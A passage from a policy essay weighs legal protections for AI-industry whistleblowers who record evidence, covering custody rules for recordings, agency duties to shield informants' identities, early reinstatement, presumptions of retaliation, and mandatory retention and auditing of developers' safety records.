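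Recording under police direction has had mixed results. The FBI's direction made Mark Whitacre's tapes lawful and useful, even though the FBI supervised him carelessly, but Rachel Hoffman and LeBron Gaither died while working under police direction. Approval also takes time, so an executive may give the crucial instruction before an official has read the employee's request.

Mosbaugh's case is the best argument against protecting only recordings that an agency has directed. He began recording months before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked him to, and Georgia law allowed it. Under such a rule, he would have had no protection for the early tapes. It would make more sense to offer official direction as an option in states like California, where recording a confidential conversation generally requires everyone's consent, and to leave employees elsewhere with the rights they already have.

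#### Keep recordings with a regulator or lawyer

The law could protect a recording on the condition that the employee promptly gives the original to a regulator or her lawyer, keeps no copy and does not publish it. This would establish the chain of custody early, make it harder for the company to accuse her of editing the file, and get sensitive audio off her phone. Mosbaugh took similar care with his tapes, which helped his case.

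However, a collection of secret recordings from AI companies would be a tempting target for spies, and a small law firm may protect it much less well than the developer would, so the rule would need to set security standards for whoever held the files. AIWI already helps insiders find lawyers, often for free, and could favour firms that meet those standards.

Official promises to protect a source can also be narrow. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a plan for reporting AI incidents to the Defense Department, with procedures to protect the sensitive information people submit. But the plan rules out adverse contract action against someone who reports in good faith only if it is taken "on the basis of that report alone", so a contractor could still worry that officials would find another basis.

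An agency might also do nothing with the recording. Gitau and colleagues would protect employees who go public when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. This protection would not extend to classified information. Their proposal could coexist with a custody rule if the law let an employee describe the danger publicly but required her to leave the recording with the agency. Journalists would have less evidence to check her story against, but the public would get the warning without the security details.

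#### Make agencies protect identities and plan for exposure

Before an agency uses an insider's evidence, it should have to work out who could identify her from its actions. If only a few people knew about a test run, demanding its logs can point to them, so it may be safer to request the logs of every run that quarter. The agency should also limit which officials know her name, warn her before taking any step likely to expose her, and agree with her in writing on what it will do if her employer finds out.

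The police record supports this duty more clearly than it supports any other addition, because Gaither and John McIntyre both died after leaks about their cooperation. In the EU, Article 16 of the Whistleblower Directive already forbids officials from revealing a whistleblower's identity without her explicit consent, except where an investigation or the rights of the accused require it. Even then, officials must normally tell her before they reveal it.

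Agencies might stop working with insiders if insiders could sue over every mistake, but the duty might achieve little if they could not sue at all. Florida's Rachel's Law has this second weakness because it gives informants no enforceable rights. One compromise would be to let an insider claim compensation when officials ignore a written plan, but not when a reasonable plan fails. No agency could promise complete secrecy in any case, since a defendant is often entitled to learn who recorded him.

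#### Restore jobs early and shift the burden of proof

Mosbaugh waited more than five years for a ruling in his favour, and the drug-industry whistleblowers' lawsuits took almost as long on average. An order restoring an employee's job or salary early in a case would help her much more than one issued years later, and SB 53 already allows such early orders.

Gitau and colleagues want to add preliminary reinstatement orders to the Senate bill, but the bill may already allow them indirectly. It adopts the procedures of an aviation law that lets the Labor Department order preliminary reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated. It would still help for Congress to authorize these orders explicitly, because in *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006), a federal appeals court refused to enforce one under a corporate fraud law that used the same procedures.

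Gitau and colleagues would also make courts presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, unless the employer proved otherwise. California's general employment law already has a similar presumption. The presumption would help because employers hold most of the evidence about their motives, but it would also apply to some innocent employers. The invented company that dismissed 12 people soon after they raised concerns would have to justify all 12 dismissals, including the five or so that were not retaliation. An employee who expected to lose her job for poor work could also file a report to make it harder to dismiss her, and an employer could avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91 to punish someone.

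The presumption seems justified despite these drawbacks because an employer with a genuine reason usually has records to support it. Reinstatement is harder to justify if colleagues no longer trust the employee or her job involves access to model weights. A court could order the company to pay her salary without bringing her back to work.

The pay that courts double would need to include equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If courts doubled only the salary, an engineer with that pay would receive about what she had lost in total, with nothing extra to punish the company. If the shares had risen in value, she could receive less than she lost.

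None of this would help her much if the company could show that it had fired her for breaking its recording ban. Early reinstatement would protect her only if the law also protected the way she gathered her evidence.

#### Make developers keep safety records

The last addition would require developers to keep the evidence behind their safety claims for several years. The evidence would include test logs with dates and model versions, security alarms, and the written reasons for each release. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years any information they redact from certain published safety documents, but this is much narrower than a duty to keep full records of every test.

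Records have often proved more than recordings could, as with the generator data at Vogtle, the papers an executive in the ADM case had overlooked at home, and the agent transcripts at OpenAI. But a developer that has to keep records may create fewer of them. Managers could settle difficult questions in person, and researchers might avoid running a test whose results could embarrass the company later. The law could partly address this by treating a missing test as a failed one if the developer had promised it in its framework, but it could do little about tests that nobody had promised to run.

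Records are also useful only if somebody reads them. According to a California Legislature analysis, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 before it passed. The Great American AI Act would require audits of large developers and give the auditors access to company materials. If auditors could compare a system card with the original logs, an employee who suspected the card was false could tell them which logs to check. She would then have much less reason to record her colleagues.
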